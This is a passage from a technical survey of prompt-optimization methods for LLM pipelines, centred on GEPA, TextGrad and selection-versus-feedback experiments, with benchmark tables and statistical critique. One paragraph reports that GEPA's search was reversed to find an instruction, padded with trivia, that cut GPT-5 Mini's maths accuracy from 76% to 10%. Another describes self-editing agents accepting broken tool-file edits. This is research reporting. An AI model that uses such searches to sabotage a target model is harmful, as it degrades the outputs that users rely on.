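| TextResNet | Criticism of the component's own work only | 4 |
| ADOPT | A corrected output based on an overall diagnosis | At least 11 |
| Target propagation | A corrected output derived from the label | 6 |
| Textual Equilibrium Propagation | Scores and advice from the component's own critic | Up to 20 rounds per module in the free phase alone |
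| OPTIMAS | Scores from a trained reward model | Only those that write new prompts |

TextResNet's figure is for a case where the blame stops at the second query. The figure for target propagation is for a deeper pipeline than the method's developers use. Three of ADOPT's calls analyse the pipeline, and their results are also used for the other failures in the same round.

A method that makes fewer calls can still need a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues report that in all their experiments, running the pipeline took far more calls than writing feedback. ADOPT, which has the most elaborate diagnosis, used 5.5 million tokens on HotPotQA, compared with 4.7 million for GEPA and 11.8 million for MIPRO. OPTIMAS needs about as many pipeline runs as TextGrad but also needs two to eight hours on a machine with eight A100 processors.

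The length of each message matters more as pipelines grow. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Textual Equilibrium Propagation and TextGrad both used about 1,900 tokens per iteration. When Chen and colleagues doubled the pipeline's scale, TextGrad's use rose to 4,224 tokens and Textual Equilibrium Propagation's rose to 2,587.

### Three methods on the same pipelines

Chen et al., Huang et al. and Wu et al. report results on the same four pipelines. The HotPotQA pipeline uses GPT-4o-mini, while the pipelines for BigCodeBench and STaRK-Prime, a search task over biomedical data, use Claude 3 Haiku. STaRK-Prime gives a higher score when the correct result ranks higher.

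| Method | HotPotQA (F1) | BigCodeBench (% passed) | PubMedQA (% correct) | STaRK-Prime (ranking score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 33.8 | 36.7 | 57.5 | 40.7 |
| TextGrad | 24.9 | 35.7 | 57.0 | 41.3 |
| MIPRO, instructions only | 44.9 | 33.8 | 60.3 | 41.4 |
| TextResNet | 46.2 | 37.9 | 60.3 | 41.8 |
| Textual Equilibrium Propagation | 48.7 | 39.0 | 62.0 | 42.7 |
| OPTIMAS | 50.5 | 38.9 | 69.1 | 50.5 |

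The scores for TextGrad and MIPRO are identical to the second decimal place in all three papers, so they count as one set of measurements. Both methods are also weak baselines. Wu and colleagues had TextGrad tune one prompt at a time and switched off MIPRO's demonstrations, which had produced most of its gain on HotPotQA in earlier tests. TextGrad lowered the HotPotQA pipeline's score by 9 points, so a 20-point lead over TextGrad is poor evidence of better credit assignment.

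OPTIMAS has the highest scores on three of the four tasks, but on those three it changes more than the prompts. On PubMedQA it also selects a language model for each step, and a method that only selects models reached 67.9%, close to OPTIMAS's 69.1%. On HotPotQA it also adjusts the number of passages retrieved, and on STaRK-Prime it also adjusts the weights that combine two relevance scores. On BigCodeBench, the fourth task, OPTIMAS changes only the prompts, and its score is level with that of Textual Equilibrium Propagation.

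The BigCodeBench test set has only 70 tasks. The three newer methods score within one task of each other, and the best of them is less than two tasks ahead of the unoptimized pipeline. On HotPotQA, which has 100 test questions, optimization clearly improves scores, but Textual Equilibrium Propagation's 3.8-point lead over instruction-only MIPRO could be due to chance.

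## Evolving prompts by reflecting on failures: GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, does much less than TextGrad or ADOPT to work out which module caused a failure. It takes the modules in turn, shows the optimizer model what each one did on a few examples, and asks for a better instruction. A bad rewrite does little harm, because GEPA tests each one immediately and drops it if the score doesn't rise. Agrawal and colleagues added to this loop a way of choosing which prompts to build on, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

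### One pass through the loop

A candidate in GEPA is a complete set of prompts for the pipeline. The developer supplies a feedback set, whose examples the optimizer model may read, and a selection set, which provides only scores. The pool of candidates starts with the original prompts, and each pass through the loop has five steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool, and pick one of its modules in rotation.
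2. Run the pipeline with that candidate on a minibatch of three examples from the feedback set. Record the traces, the scores and any comments from the evaluator.
3. Show the optimizer model the module's instruction and these records, and ask for a new instruction.
4. Run the pipeline with the new instruction on the same three examples, and discard the rewrite unless the score improves.
5. Score a surviving candidate on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

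When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

Suppose the minibatch includes the failed run about *The Salt Lantern*. If the optimizer model is rewriting module 2's prompt, it can do little with that example, and the new prompt will probably fail at step 4. If it is rewriting module 1's prompt, the trace contains both the director's name and the query that left it out.

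GEPA solved almost exactly this problem on HotpotQA. The instruction for the second query began as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." and grew to several hundred words. The final version warns against paraphrasing the original question and advises searching for things that the first results mention but the question doesn't. In one of its examples, the first search for a region's population found only a parish, and the suggested second query is "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

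GEPA explicitly asks the optimizer model to put every niche fact about the task into the instruction, because the target model may not have that information later. This can make prompts long and too specific to the training tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a prompt for a command-line agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and 195 after a second. The added lines were lessons about individual tasks and did not carry over well to others. With very little training data, optimization can make a prompt much worse. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on test questions, while the starting prompt had scored 62.4%.

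### Comments from the evaluator

Many metrics produce text and then discard it. A compiler may print an exact error message, but the metric reduces the failure to a 0. With GEPA, the developer supplies a feedback function that returns this text along with the score. For the paper's two search tasks, the function lists the relevant documents still missing after each search. For a task about following formatting rules, it lists the rules the answer satisfied and the ones it broke.

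Such comments had their largest effect in a preliminary experiment where GPT-4o wrote programs for an AMD chip, hardware it had little knowledge of. The score was the share of the chip's vector capacity that each program used. With up to ten rounds of corrections per program, GPT-4o averaged 4.25%. Retrieving passages from technical manuals raised this to 16.33%, and adding MIPROv2 raised it to 19.03%. A single prompt from GEPA reached 26.85% without retrieval while GPT-4o wrote the programs. During GEPA's search, the feedback function could use each compiler error to look up the relevant part of a manual, so the final prompt already contained some of the manuals' information. GEPA optimized the prompt on the same programs used to score it, so the result is weak evidence of how well the prompt would work on new ones.

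The loop can also search for harmful prompts if the developer reverses the score. Agrawal and colleagues searched for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths without changing the task. The resulting instruction included trivia about honey and the Nile, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most cases, the model ended its response with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

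### How much three examples can tell

The test at step 4 is very coarse. Suppose the current candidate is right half the time and all outcomes are independent. Then a rewrite that makes no difference passes 34% of the time, one that raises accuracy to 60% passes 44%, and one that lowers it to 40% passes 25%. The optimizer model has also just read the three examples, so a rewrite that memorizes them has a good chance of passing.

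*What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) measured the problem on agents that edit their own prompts and tool files. With three trials per decision, GEPA's rule accepted 4 of 9 edits that came with a broken tool file, about the same rate as for edits that kept the file (36 of 87). With ten trials, it accepted none of the 12 edits with a broken file and 29 of the 74 that kept the file.

Scoring candidates on the selection set eliminates many of the bad rewrites that pass the minibatch test, but it uses most of the rollout budget. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, GEPA made 64 calls to the optimizer model and used 6,871 rollouts. At six rollouts per rewrite, the minibatches account for about 384 rollouts. The remaining 94% would have gone to the 300-example selection set, enough to score about 21 candidates.

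In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) postpone full scoring until they have built a pool of 100 prompts using only small tests. They then score 20 of those prompts in full, compared with 30 for GEPA in the same experiments. One version of their method chooses the 20 at random, and the other uses a small neural network to predict which will score well. Neither version was consistently better than the other. One or the other came first in seven of ten comparisons, though having two versions gave the method an extra chance to win.

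### Pareto selection

Always building on the best candidate can waste the budget. In one run, that strategy found an improvement at the first attempt and then spent all its remaining rollouts failing to improve it further. GEPA instead looks at which candidates do best on each example. Suppose three candidates have these scores on a selection set of four examples:

| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average | Chance of being picked |
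|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 3/4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/4 |

GEPA first lists the top scorers on each example: A and B on the first two, B on the third and C on the fourth. It then removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. B dominates A, so A drops out. (According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), a dominated candidate stays in the pool but cannot become a parent.) Finally, GEPA picks a parent with probability

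$$P(\Phi) = \frac{f(\Phi)}{\sum_{\Phi'} f(\Phi')},$$

where $f(\Phi)$ is the number of examples on which candidate $\Phi$ has the top score. B leads on three examples and C on one.

C has the lowest average, but it has solved something that neither A nor B can. A search that always took the best candidate would never return to C, and a beam search that kept two would keep A and B. GEPA builds on C a quarter of the time, and one of C's descendants may succeed both where C did and where B does.

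GEPA cannot distinguish a lucky success from one that reflects a useful new strategy. A weak candidate with a 5% chance of solving each of 20 hard questions will solve at least one of them 64% of the time.

Still, the method worked well in the paper's ablation, which changed only the selection rule. Averaged over four tasks with Qwen3-8B, Pareto selection gained 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 for always taking the best candidate and 5.1 for a beam search with four candidates. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, repeated GEPA runs with Qwen3-8B and found that scores varied from run to run with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points per task. At 3 points per task, the gap between two four-task averages would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so Pareto selection's lead of more than 6 points is probably not due to chance.

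Another way to keep a search diverse is to evolve separate populations of prompts, as *C-Evolve* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does. It rates each prompt by how well the prompt works in a group whose members vote on the answer. With Qwen3-8B, the final groups scored about 3 to 5 points higher than GEPA on HotpotQA and IFBench, but every prompt in a group has to answer every question.

### Merging two candidates

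GEPA's optional merge step combines improvements from different lines of descent, such as a better instruction for module 1 in one and for module 2 in another, without calling the optimizer model. It picks two candidates that share an ancestor and score at least as well as that ancestor, where neither candidate descends from the other. For each module, it takes the version that has changed since the ancestor. If both have changed, it takes the one from the higher-scoring candidate.

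With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the average over six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4. With Qwen3-8B, it lowered the average from 54.9 to 52.4, mainly because the score on IFBench fell from 38.6 to 28.2. Agrawal and colleagues suggest the merges came at the wrong time for Qwen3-8B.

Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation with three rules for when to merge and three for how to combine conflicting instructions. For each of ten model-task pairs, at least one of the nine combinations beat GEPA without merging. They conclude that merging can help when configured well. But this is weak evidence, because even if merging had no effect, the best of nine runs would beat a tenth run 90% of the time. The winning combination also changed between repetitions in several cases.

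Their other measurements are clearer evidence that GEPA's gains come from reflection. With Qwen3-8B, rewrites by the optimizer model raised the selection score about ten times as much on average as merges did. With GPT-4.1 Mini, merges slightly lowered the score on average. The text of the prompts barely helped predict which merges GEPA would accept.

### Results on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other optimizers on two search tasks (HotpotQA and HoVer), two sets of maths problems (AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math), IFBench, which tests precise instruction-following, and PUPA, in which a trusted model must get help from an untrusted one without revealing private information. These are the test scores with Qwen3-8B:

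| Method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 20.0 | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 54.9 |

And these are the scores with GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights are not available for GRPO:

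| Method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 38.0 | 47.8 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 53.0 |
| Trace (OptoPrime) | 60.3 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 74.2 | 45.3 | 60.7 | 56.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 83.4 | 51.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | 62.3 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 85.7 | 46.7 | 63.8 | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 69.0 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 94.5 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 65.2 |

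With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised scores by an average of 12.2 points, about twice as much as TextGrad (6.1) and MIPROv2 (5.6), and far more than Trace (3.3). All four had similar rollout budgets. The six GEPA runs cost $86 in total, and the six MIPROv2 runs cost $76.

The result reverses the 2024 finding that demonstrations usually help more than instructions. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to newer models, which follow long instructions better. Demonstrations still helped MIPROv2 on HotpotQA, where it scored 58.0 with them and 38.0 without. On PUPA, they lowered its score from 91.9 to 83.4.

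With Qwen3-8B, nearly two-thirds of GEPA's total improvement came from the two search tasks. On these tasks, the feedback named the missing documents after each search, information that GRPO never received. TextGrad and Trace received the same feedback function, but without separate feedback for each module. Part of GEPA's lead may therefore come from better information rather than a better method of searching for prompts.

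GRPO scored higher than GEPA on AIME-2025, 38.0 to 32.0. The test has only 30 problems, each attempted five times, so the gap is about two problems. Training the weights may still have an advantage here, since it is easier to describe a search engine's quirks in a prompt than to make a model better at hard maths with one.

The figure of "up to 35× fewer rollouts" than GRPO counts only the rollouts GEPA used before it found its best prompt, which on IFBench took 678 against GRPO's 24,000. There was no way to tell at that point that no better prompt would follow, and the run continued to 3,593 rollouts. On average, GRPO used about six times as many rollouts in total as GEPA. Counting only rollouts on the feedback set, GEPA needed between 79 and 737 to find its best prompts.

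GRPO might have done better with more training, since recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The main runs also used LoRA, which needs fewer resources because it freezes the model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. To check whether LoRA had limited GRPO, Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a version of HoVer with two searches. GEPA's lead was about the same, which is reassuring, though they checked only one task.

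Zhao and colleagues later measured lower scores for GEPA. In three runs on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, without merging, it averaged 58.2, compared with 69.0 in the table. The standard deviation was 4.0, so a single run does not measure GEPA's performance precisely. On HoVer it averaged 46.2, compared with 51.7. Zhao and colleagues used the same budgets and starting prompts, but differences in the retrieval set-up may explain some of the gap.

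GEPA helps most when the starting prompt is bad. *ESPO* (2026) started every optimizer with deliberately weak instructions, which averaged 31.1% across seven datasets. Adding bootstrapped demonstrations lowered the average to 29.7%, because the examples came from a pipeline that was following misleading instructions. GEPA raised it to 70.9%, and ESPO, a newer method that also uses written diagnoses of errors, reached 74.7%.

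### How much a rollout can teach

Agrawal and colleagues argue that GEPA needs fewer rollouts because a model can learn more from language than from a score. If each score is pass or fail, GRPO's 24,000 rollouts provide at most 24,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes, about the size of 500 words of plain text. GEPA's optimizer model can read more than that in a single minibatch.

But the amount of text is a poor measure of what an optimizer can learn from it. Most of a trace is irrelevant to the failure, and the optimizer model may misread the rest. The comparison also understates how much information reinforcement learning uses, because GRPO's gradient depends on every sampled token as well as the score.

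An instruction can supply a missing fact or strategy, but it helps only if the target model is capable of carrying it out. The paper's ablations vary selection and merging but never remove the textual feedback, so they don't show that the feedback was responsible for the gains. In a later experiment, a method that simply generates prompts and selects among them matched GEPA's average.

### Training weights on written feedback

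Several groups in 2026 have tried to get the benefits of both approaches by using written feedback to train the weights. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, start from the fact that a model can often correct an answer after reading a criticism of it. Their first method trains the model to give the corrected answer straight away. The model answers question $x$, receives a criticism, and writes a revised answer $y_1$. Each revised answer then contributes

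$$\big(r(y_1) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$$

to the gradient, where $r(y_1)$ is its score. The probability is for writing $y_1$ in response to the question alone, without the criticism.

The baseline $b$ is the average score of the first answers. Suppose one of four first answers is right, and all four revised answers are right. GRPO would subtract the revised answers' own average, 1, so each would have an advantage of 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. Subtracting 0.25 instead gives each revised answer an advantage of 0.75, so the model learns from the corrections until its first answers are just as good.

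The second method keeps ordinary reinforcement learning but also trains the model to predict the criticism. Both methods beat GRPO. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on the first attempt. Feedback Descent improves text without changing the weights.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Feedback Descent | Learning corrected answers | Predicting criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
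| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 5.5 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 3.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 41.5 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The improvement is large on the puzzles and modest on maths. When Song and colleagues replaced each criticism with a sentence that marked the answer only as correct or incorrect, the first method did worse, so the content of the criticism mattered. The criticism came from a model with 235 billion weights, though, so some of the gain may come from a small model learning from a much larger one. Feedback Descent did no better than the untrained model on the puzzles, which shows the limits of changing only text.

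Written feedback can also help when every answer in a group fails, which otherwise gives GRPO no training signal. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show the model all of its failed answers to a question, with criticisms of them, and ask for better ones. If a new answer succeeds, it can replace one of the failures. One replacement in a group of eight failures raises the average score to 0.125, so the successful answer gets an advantage of 0.875, and the seven remaining failures get $-0.125$ each. (This version doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) The method took less than half as many steps to match the final performance of training on scores alone. However, it generates a second group of answers for every question, which could cancel much of the saving.

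Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback such as runtime errors to get a separate training signal for each token. The model predicts each token of its answer again with the feedback in its context, and training moves its original predictions towards the new ones.

Some tasks have no automatic score. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied two of them, writing short stories and planning AI alignment experiments, with versions of Claude Opus standing in for human experts. They used the expert's written assessments to train a smaller grading model, which then supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. For stories, a grader trained only on the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 training steps, as its scores kept rising while the expert's fell. A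 grader trained on the full assessments stayed reliable much longer.

Ye and Benton also tried GEPA-style prompt optimization. They measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. Prompt optimization achieved 0% for stories and 25% for research plans. Training on written assessments achieved 100% for both, though for stories this was at its most expensive setting. The comparison was uneven because the prompt optimizer had only hundreds to a few thousand expert assessments, fewer than most of the training runs.

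GEPA can also run alongside weight training. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) treats the prompt as "fast weights" that adapt quickly while the model's own weights change slowly. In *P^2O* (2026), prompts written by a stronger optimizer model averaged 24.4% on hard maths problems, compared with 16.2% for those written by a weaker one, but they did not produce better trained weights. The paper argues that a prompt helps training only if it brings out behaviour that the model can learn to produce without it.

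### Which parts of reflection matter

GEPA reads three traces, writes a new instruction and discards its diagnosis. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) tests six ways to improve on that kind of loop. The prompts contain a playbook, which is a list of rules for an agent. The basic method, ACE, studies one failed run at a time and edits individual rules. The tests cover eight settings across three benchmarks and two small models, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the optimizer model.

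Averaged over the eight settings, the original playbooks scored 64.0, ACE 68.7 and all six additions together 71.9. The table shows how this average changed when the researchers added one element to ACE or removed one from the full set:

| Element | What it does | Added to ACE | Removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured diagnosis | Asks for the type of failure, its root cause and the gap in the playbook | +3.5 | 0.0 |
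| Grouped rollouts | Compares a success and a failure on the same task | +3.3 | −4.8 |
| Optimizer state | Keeps a record of past edits and the reasons for them | +2.7 | −3.3 |
| Batching | Combines the diagnoses of three failures | +0.9 | −4.0 |
| Failure replay | Returns to tasks that failed earlier | +0.8 | −5.0 |
| Annotated runs | Has the agent note which rules it used | −0.7 | −2.6 |

Adding structured diagnosis alone worked as well as adding everything, and removing it from the full set made no difference on average. Failure replay did little by itself, but removing it lowered scores the most. Almost half of that drop comes from one setting, a web research task with 150 test questions, where the score fell by 18 points. Differences of a point or two in the table could easily be chance. Grouped rollouts have the most consistent support, since they helped on average in both tests and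 removing them never raised a score. They give the optimizer model the same kind of comparison that GRPO makes with numbers.

GEPA averaged 66.0 in these tests. It improved the original playbook in five settings but made the playbook worse in the other three, all on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by writing code. One of those scores fell by 9.1 points. Vassilyev and colleagues ran GEPA in its lightest mode to match their own budget, so a longer search might have done better.

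They also varied the models that diagnose failures and edit the playbook. The strongest model was often a good choice for diagnosis, but the mid-sized Claude Sonnet was the most reliable editor. They suggest that a stronger model may reinterpret the diagnosis instead of carrying it out. The initial playbook mattered even more. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the six additions improved on ACE by 28.2 points when the playbook began empty, but by only 0.9 points when it began with nine good rules.

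## Whether the feedback or the selection improves the prompt

Most optimizers based on written feedback rewrite the prompt after reading failures, then test the new version on other examples before keeping it. Either step could explain a higher final score. The criticism may point towards a better prompt, much as a gradient points towards a lower loss. Or the optimizer model may write plausible prompts regardless of the feedback, and validation picks a good one.

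If prompts improve because the criticism indicates how to change them, false criticism should produce worse prompts. If they improve because validation selects the better candidates, false criticism should matter little, and skipping validation should produce worse prompts.

### Training on wrong answers

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests what it calls the gradient hypothesis, that a language model's feedback behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The test sets were GPQA Diamond and two tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. In Web of Lies, the model has to work out who is telling the truth, and in Multistep Arithmetic it has to apply newly defined operators.

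Each run started from a short prompt and updated it ten times, using three training questions per update. An update took three calls, as in TextGrad: criticism of the answers, criticism of the prompt and a rewrite. In "naive" runs, the new prompt always replaced the old one. In "validated" runs, the optimizer wrote three versions and kept the best, provided it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions. Melcer and colleagues then changed one part of this procedure at a time:

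| Change | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers in place of the correct ones | No significant loss in 12 comparisons |
| No answers at all | Significant loss in naive runs on Web of Lies, none elsewhere |
| One call per update instead of three | Significant loss in naive runs on Web of Lies, none elsewhere |
| Validation added | No significant gain in 24 comparisons |
| Prompt reworded without any training questions | No significant gain over the starting prompt |
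| Prompt "improved" without any training questions | Significant gain on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the gradient hypothesis. A neural network trained on wrong labels learns to give wrong answers. On GPQA, the false label was always the option after the correct one, a rule that a prompt could state in one sentence. The rule never appeared in the prompts, even when Melcer and colleagues extended training to 100 updates on the same 30 questions. With correct labels, the longer training didn't cause overfitting either: accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one.

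They attribute this to the optimizer mostly adding general advice, such as reasoning step by step, keeping the answer within the length limit, or not giving up and answering "unknown". The optimizer model can write such advice even from false labels. On Web of Lies, it can still learn from a random label that "unknown" is usually the wrong answer, which may be why removing the labels did more harm than falsifying them. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) describes a similar tolerance. When 20% to 60% of the outside evaluations were reversed, the noise was partly offset by comments on individual turns of the conversation, which didn't depend on those evaluations.

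But these results aren't evidence for selection either, because the naive runs didn't use it. They suggest that much of the gain comes from the optimizer model's general knowledge of good prompts. Reading the task's questions and the target model's answers still helped somewhat, since the three-call method beat the "improve" request on Multistep Arithmetic with and without validation, and on Web of Lies without validation.

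### What 30 runs can detect and five cannot

"No significant loss" can mean that there was no loss or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Melcer and colleagues calculated it for an effect size of $d = 0.8$, where

$$d = \frac{\text{difference between the two average scores}}{\text{standard deviation between runs}}.$$

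Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and wrong answers lower the true average by 4 points. The test would detect this loss 79% of the time with 30 runs per setting, as in the naive experiments, but only 12% of the time with five, as in the validated experiments. With five runs, the loss would have to be about 12 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

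The evidence that wrong answers do no harm therefore comes almost entirely from the six naive comparisons. Their p-values (the chance of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect) range from 0.23 to 0.87. A large loss is unlikely, but 30 runs would detect a 2-point loss only about a quarter of the time. The comparisons between naive and validated runs had 18% power, so they provide very little evidence about whether validation works. More runs would have been expensive, since the experiments already cost about $42,500 in total at list prices.

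Showing that false feedback works as well as true feedback requires an equivalence test. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, ran one on models that write tests for computer programs. In the real condition, the model learned which faults each of its earlier tests had caught. In the placebo condition, it received the same amount of feedback, but with the tests and faults shuffled. The researchers decided beforehand to call the two conditions equivalent only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lay within 2 points of zero. On 138 held-out tasks, real feedback scored 2.0 points higher than the placebo with one model (interval 0.1 to 3.9) and 0.3 higher with the other (−1.4 to 2.03). Neither result met the rule for equivalence or showed a clear benefit. The study did not test prompt optimization, but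 the same placebo would suit it well.

### A useful rule from a false criticism

Validation did help in one variant of the experiment by Melcer and colleagues. They replaced the answer labels with a second language model, the critic, which scored each answer from 0 to 100. On Web of Lies, validated runs outperformed naive ones ($p < 0.0001$).

Validation could help by rejecting bad rewrites or by offering more rewrites to choose from. To separate these effects, the researchers ran 40 more naive runs, and 15 validated runs for each number of rewrites from one to five. Validation brought no significant gain with one rewrite per update, when it can only accept or reject ($p = 0.44$), but it brought a significant gain with five ($p = 0.0014$). In this setting, the benefit came mainly from choosing among many prompts, as the selection explanation predicts.

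The content of the feedback can still matter, as one of the best prompts from these runs shows. In some Web of Lies puzzles, a person's honesty can't be determined, so "unknown" is sometimes correct, but the model gives that answer far too often. The critic marked one "unknown" answer wrong, although it was partly right, and stated that the puzzle had a definite solution. The next call generalized this into a claim that the puzzles are "designed to have definitive answers", and the rewritten prompt instructed the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely.

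When Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately, only this one affected accuracy. Correct labels led to softer, more truthful advice, such as trying several approaches first, but the model often ignored it and gave up. The false criticism changed the prompt in a useful direction, but the change helped because "unknown" answers are rare.

### A control that never reads a failure

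Another way to measure what feedback contributes is to remove it and keep the selection. Chen, in *Simplicity Goes Far*, did this with a control called Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), which reuses APE's recipe of writing instructions from examples. It shows a language model a few random training examples, asks for a prompt, scores that prompt on 15 to 50 validation examples, and keeps it if it is the best so far. The model that writes the prompts never sees a failed run, a criticism or an earlier prompt. These are the test scores with GPT-4.1 Mini:

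| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | DCPS | GEPA rollouts | DCPS rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

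DCPS roughly matched GEPA's average score with 55% fewer rollouts and at 32% lower cost. With Qwen3-8B, DCPS averaged 62.05 and GEPA averaged 62.46. On most tasks, DCPS tried only 20 prompts. Its prompts were also much shorter than GEPA's. On PUPA, its prompt for removing private details gives one general rule in 742 characters, while GEPA's prompt is about 6,000 characters long and full of exceptions taken from particular runs.

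The tie depends partly on which HoVer run is counted. Chen first ran DCPS on HoVer with 620 rollouts, and it scored 45.7, below GEPA. The table uses a second run with a rollout budget as large as GEPA's. With the first run, DCPS would average 59.6 using about a sixth of GEPA's rollouts. But the table uses the short run on HotpotQA, where a longer one scored 63.7. Most of the results are single runs, and GEPA's scores vary by several points between runs, so the exact tie is a coincidence and the ranking on any one task could change.

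GEPA also differs from DCPS in more than its feedback. It uses Pareto selection and builds on earlier prompts, so its lead on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math could come from any of these three differences. Still, the control shows that much of the gain people credit to reflection can be achieved without it.

Chen ran a cleaner comparison on StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Chen froze that model and left the rest unchanged. On standard classification tasks, the frozen version averaged 77.1 and the trained one 76.7, and the frozen version cost about a third as much. But training the model helped on broader tasks, by 1.8 points on MMLU and 2.3 points on a set of generation tasks.

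### Validation scores far above test scores

Selection has its own weakness, which is clear from the validation scores of the prompts DCPS chose:

| Task and model | Validation | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 96.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |
| IFBench, Qwen3-8B | 88.3 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| AIME-2025, GPT-4.1 Mini | 80.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| AIME-2025, Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 55.3 | 11.4 |

Chen attributes such gaps to small validation sets and to selecting the highest-scoring prompt. That is plausible for AIME-2025, where luck alone would raise the best score by about 24 points with 20 prompts and 15 examples. For IFBench, which used 30 examples, the same calculation gives about 17 points, so most of the 45-point gap must have another cause. The validation examples were probably much easier than the test examples or of a different type.

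The choice of validation problems also mattered on AIME-2025. With Qwen3-8B, Chen first validated on the first 15 of 45 problems, and the winning prompt scored 73.3% on them but 46.0% on the test. When Chen used a random 15 instead, the winning prompt scored lower in validation (66.7%) but higher on the test (55.3%). On LiveBench-Math, tripling the number of rollouts raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

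A developer can estimate how much of a validation gain is luck by simulating prompts that are no better than the original. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, took the difference in score between the chosen prompt and the original on each example, shifted these differences to average zero, and flipped their signs at random. They simulated as many prompts as the optimizer had tried, recorded the best result, and repeated this 20,000 times.

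SkillOpt and GEPA each had a reported gain of 6 points on MATH-500 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the model, had made 20 attempts on 50 examples. Luck alone typically produces a 6.2-point gain in that case, and SkillOpt's gain on test questions was 0.4 points. GEPA had fully scored three candidates on 100 examples, where luck produces a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time. With GEPA, test accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%.

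### The same search with different evidence

The most direct comparison keeps the search fixed and changes only what the optimizer model reads. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, did this with a simplified version of GEPA, using Qwen3.5-9B to answer the questions and to rewrite a single prompt. Every version chose its final prompt on a separate set of 98 to 150 examples. The table gives the gain over the starting prompt in percentage points:

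| What the optimizer model read | LiveBench-Math | Other four datasets, average | All five, average |
|---|---|---|---|
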